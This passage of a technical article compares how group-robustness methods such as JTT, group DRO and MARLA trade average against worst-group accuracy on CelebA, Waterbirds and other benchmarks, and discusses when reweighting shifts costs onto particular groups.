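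Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, explain how training can reach the frontier. Give each group a fixed positive weight $w_g$ and minimize

$$\sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

A model that minimises a weighted sum of the group losses is Pareto efficient, because a model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower sum. ERM weights each group by its share of the data, so it is also on the frontier, at a point that favours large groups. If the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights can reach or approach every point on the frontier.

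Other ways of making a model fairer lack this guarantee. Tanji and colleagues trained a logistic regression on employment data and added a penalty for unfairness. As they increased the penalty, the losses for men and women moved well away from the frontier, so another model could have had a lower loss for both.

The guarantee applies only loosely to JTT. JTT gives members of the same group different weights, depending on whether the first model misclassified them. Neural networks also may not reach the lowest possible training loss, and a low training loss doesn't ensure high test accuracy.

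Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy also reduce the group results to two numbers. A model can be efficient across all four groups and still score badly on both, if it favours a group that is neither the largest nor the worst off. JTT may do this on CelebA, where most of its error set consists of blond women, whom ERM already classified with 89.1% accuracy.

On CelebA, group DRO had an average accuracy of 92.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, against 88.0% and 81.1% for JTT. JTT's worst-group accuracy therefore did not require losing at least 4.9 of the 7.6 points of average accuracy that it lost. Group DRO was also better on both measures on MultiNLI, where it avoided 2.8 of the 3.8 points JTT lost, and on Waterbirds, where it avoided only 0.2 of 4.0. On CivilComments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points higher than JTT's, but its average accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

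Part of the gap arises because group DRO had true group labels, while JTT relied on an imprecise guess. How a method uses group information also matters. When Liu and colleagues used true labels to upweight every CelebA image that goes against the correlation, average accuracy was 93.4% but worst-group accuracy was only 57.2%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 31.7 points higher, and its average accuracy was half a point lower.

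Poison samples give a more direct measure of how much accuracy a bad guess loses, because removing them from the selected examples changes little else. In the Waterbirds backdoor test of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, JTT's average accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 91.0% when the poison samples got no extra weight. The clustering method GEORGE lost more, scoring 79.4% against 93.1%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, JTT's average was 76.2% against 90.2%. Worst-group accuracy fell in these comparisons too, so the neglected group did not benefit from the loss in average accuracy.

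(Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues describe their average as accuracy over the entire test set, but some of their Waterbirds figures must use other weights. One model in their tests of the defence EPIc has a worst-group accuracy of 50.2% and an average of 95.8%. Even the smallest groups make up about 11% of the test images, so a plain average could not exceed 94.5%. They probably weighted the groups by their training shares.)

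In two other cases, average and worst-group accuracy fell together. Updating JTT's error set frequently on Waterbirds lowered both. Average accuracy was 86.3% with an update every 20 epochs and 93.1% with one every 50. On the GRACE hospital records, where Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings without group labels, AFR's average accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 95.1% for ERM, and its worst-group accuracy also fell sharply.

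Some kinds of rebalancing barely lower average accuracy. Hill and colleagues compared ERM with three ways of balancing the classes on Waterbirds and CelebA, using a small Swin network. All four methods had high and nearly identical average accuracy.

### How close recent methods come to no loss

On CelebA, Gourabathina and colleagues' MARLA (also called LEIA) had a much higher worst-group accuracy than their ERM network, with no loss of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% for MARLA and 57.6% for ERM, while average accuracy was 95.2% and 95.0%. MARLA's average was the same without group labels for validation.

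The next table compares this result with others on CelebA. The last method, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, adds a penalty based on the network's features, and its figures are for one of its settings.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (Liu and colleagues) | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MARLA | 95.2% | 85.0% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
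| Embedding regularization | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| GIC | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| AFR | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| CnC | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| JTT | 88.0% | 81.1% |

The first four methods in the table give the best tradeoffs between average and worst-group accuracy. Each of the last four is worse on both measures than some other method in the table. Moving from ERM to MARLA lowers average accuracy by 0.4 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 37.8, but moving from MARLA to embedding regularization lowers average accuracy by 2.7 points and raises worst-group accuracy by only 6.1. The loss in average accuracy per point gained therefore grows as worst-group accuracy rises. These methods differ in training and supervision, and a better one could still reduce the loss, so the results give only an upper estimate of how much average accuracy must be given up.

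With group labels for validation, MARLA had higher average accuracy than ERM on five of six other datasets. One of the five is CivilComments, where the result depends on which ERM model is used. In the main comparison, MARLA reached 90.9% and ERM 85.4%, but ERM reached 92.3% in another test in the same paper, 1.4 points above MARLA.

Average accuracy fell substantially on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with some rare findings. ERM had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%, while MARLA had 79.6% and 75.2%. When Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings without using group labels, every method with a worst-group accuracy above 70% had an average accuracy between 76% and 80%. The rarity of the findings probably explains much of the drop, because a model that seldom reports a rare finding is right about most patients, and one that reports it more often raises more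 false alarms.

### When a real trade-off remains

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; revised October 2026) studies a conflict that no amount of data removes. The inputs relate to the outcome differently in two groups, red and blue, but one model has to serve both. Under a common reading of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, lenders may not use different models for different groups.

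Suppose there is one input, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The outcome is the input plus noise for the red group, and noise alone for the blue group, with a noise variance of 1. A model that multiplies the input by a single slope $b$ has squared errors of

$$L_{\text{red}} = 1 + (b-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{blue}} = 1 + b^2.$$

If red has weight $w$ and blue has weight $1-w$, the best slope is $b = w$. When 90% of the population is red, ERM gives a slope of 0.9, with errors of 1.01 for red and 1.81 for blue and a population average of 1.09. Equal weights give a slope of 0.5 and an error of 1.25 for both groups, which lowers the worst group's error from 1.81 but raises the average from 1.09. Giving blue more than half the weight would raise red's error above blue's.

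Limited capacity causes this conflict. A model that could use a different slope for each group would have an error of 1.00 for both. Waterbirds doesn't have this conflict when the bird is clearly visible, because one rule based on the bird is right on both backgrounds. A model too small to learn that rule, or a last layer with poor features, could still have to favour one group over another.

Fallah and colleagues define the frontier slightly differently from Tanji and colleagues. One model beats another if it has no higher error for either group, no larger gap between the groups, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. A model can therefore be on the frontier because its gap is smaller, even if another model is better for both groups. Such a model is no use for raising worst-group accuracy.

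Limited data is another cause. The frontier describes the best possible models, and a model trained on few samples falls short of them. Fallah and colleagues prove that estimation error can raise one group's loss while lowering the other's, so a developer who chooses equal weights can still end up with a model that favours one group.

In the linear setting, part of the shortfall comes from noise in the outcomes. If the developer also has to estimate how the inputs vary within each group, this adds an error that grows with the difference between the groups' true relationships between inputs and outcomes. When those relationships are very different, it is best to collect similar numbers of examples from each group, even if the developer cares more about one. The worst-case gap between the target and the trained model shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the gap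 takes about four times as many examples.

Upweighting can't replace these examples. It changes how much a group counts but adds no information about the group. A standard formula for weighted averages illustrates the cost. If all four Waterbirds groups have equal total weight, the 4,795 images are only as informative as

$$\frac{4^2}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{1057}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}} \approx 650$$

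equally weighted ones, because the 56 waterbirds on land carry a quarter of the total weight. The formula assumes equal noise in every group, and neural networks are more complicated than averages, but the loss of precision is similar in kind.

Pretrained networks need fewer examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran JTT with a ResNet-50 on poisoned Waterbirds data, without upweighting the poison. A pretrained network reached 90.8% average accuracy and 84.7% worst-group accuracy. The same network trained from scratch reached 61.0% and 37.8%.

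A trade-off also remains when *the attribute is informative in deployment*. Suppose a model meets the same mix of images as in the Waterbirds training set, and one photograph shows a blurred bird on water. The shape of the bird is twice as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. In the training set, 1,057 of the birds on water are waterbirds and 184 are landbirds, so the odds that this one is a waterbird are

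$$\frac{1057}{184} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 2.9,$$

or about 74%. The most accurate answer is "waterbird", which is wrong for every landbird on water that looks like this. A model that ignores the background would answer "landbird" and be wrong 74% of the time. With unlimited data and capacity, the conflict would still exist for blurred birds, though not for clear ones. If the model instead meets landbirds and waterbirds equally often on each background, the background says nothing about the label and ignoring it costs nothing.

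### How the upweight factor moves a model along the curve

In JTT, the upweight factor controls how far training moves away from ERM. When the factor is 1, each group's share of the training mixture equals its share of the original data. As the factor grows, each group's share moves towards its share of the error set. On Waterbirds, more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water.

The error set therefore determines how much each group's weight increases relative to the others, and the factor only scales these increases. Raising the factor to give waterbirds on land more weight also gives more to waterbirds on water. Group DRO can adjust each group's weight separately, which may be why it often finds a better balance.

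Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried four factors on Waterbirds with a ResNet-18. The figures below are from the runs where they left the poison samples in the training set but did not upweight them. The second column is calculated from the shares of each group that JTT selected.

| Upweight factor | Selected images' share of the training mixture | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
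| 20 | 61% | 93.0% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 92.6% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 89% | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| 150 | 92% | 84.3% | 73.0% |

Raising the factor from 20 to 50 increased worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. Raising it from 50 to 100 increased worst-group accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6. A developer who cares about both measures might well prefer 50, but tuning by worst-group accuracy alone selects 100.

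With a factor of 150, worst-group and average accuracy were both lower than with any other factor, so lower average accuracy no longer came with higher worst-group accuracy. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues think the selected images appeared too often relative to the rest. But the mixture hardly changed between 100 and 150, and the results at 150 varied a lot across the three runs, with standard deviations of 13.2 points for worst-group accuracy and 7.1 for average accuracy. Some of those runs may simply have trained badly.

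### Who bears the cost

On CelebA, JTT lost accuracy mostly on people who are not blond. ERM classified 97.1% of them correctly, while JTT's average and worst-group accuracy imply that it classified between 85.9% and 89.2% correctly. This is consistent with the makeup of the error set, which is mostly blond people, since training on many copies of their images makes a model more likely to predict "blond".

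The cost can also fall on a small group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, published simulations in November 2026 of an older method that uses known group labels. The method makes an attribute $a$ statistically independent of the label $y$ in the training data by giving each example the weight

$$\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}.$$

They simulated an outcome, such as an illness, in two populations, A and B. In the condition with the greatest harm, A made up 20% of the data, and 13.5% of A's members were ill, compared with 10% of B's. The overall rate was 10.7%. An ill member of A therefore had a weight of only $0.107/0.135 \approx 0.79$, and a healthy one had a weight slightly above 1.

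Across 3,000 simulated datasets, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of ill members of A without reweighting and 36.8% with it, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of A. The gap in miss rates between A and B narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the increase in A's miss rate. When the population with the higher rate was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 percentage points.

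Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Judging from the published figures, accuracy within A also barely changed, even though reweighting harmed the group. Per 10,000 members of A, reweighting removed about 154 positive predictions, of which 82 were correct and 72 were false alarms, for a net increase of about 10 errors. The harm is visible when groups combine label and attribute, as in Waterbirds, because accuracy on ill members of A fell from 69.3% to 63.2%.

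Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for logistic regression models that include the attribute. Reweighting changes a population's predicted log-odds by

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(y=1 \mid a), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Predictions therefore move towards the overall rate. They move less for a large population than for a small one, because the large population largely determines that rate. In the simulations, the shift for the population with the higher rate was −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority.

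Size isn't always decisive, though. For Waterbirds, the formula gives a shift of about −2.9 for images with water and +2.9 for images with land, although nearly three times as many images have land. The shifts are equally large because the background agrees with the label for 95% of both kinds of bird. The birds most at risk of being misclassified are those a model recognized partly by their background, such as a blurred waterbird on water.

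Reweighting raised the miss rate of a minority with the higher rate of illness by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried. With a decision tree, the two populations had almost equal miss rates beforehand, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points. But reweighting helped a minority with a lower rate of illness, whose miss rate fell by 11.2 points under logistic regression.

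The simulations used one attribute, one decision threshold and correct labels. In real medical records, a population may appear to have a low rate of illness because doctors screen fewer of its members. Reweighting would then raise its predicted risk and might correct part of the error in the records. JTT instead upweights the cases its first model misses, so these results don't predict which groups would lose accuracy under JTT. A developer can find out only by comparing accuracy on every group before and after reweighting, which requires group labels for at least some of the data.
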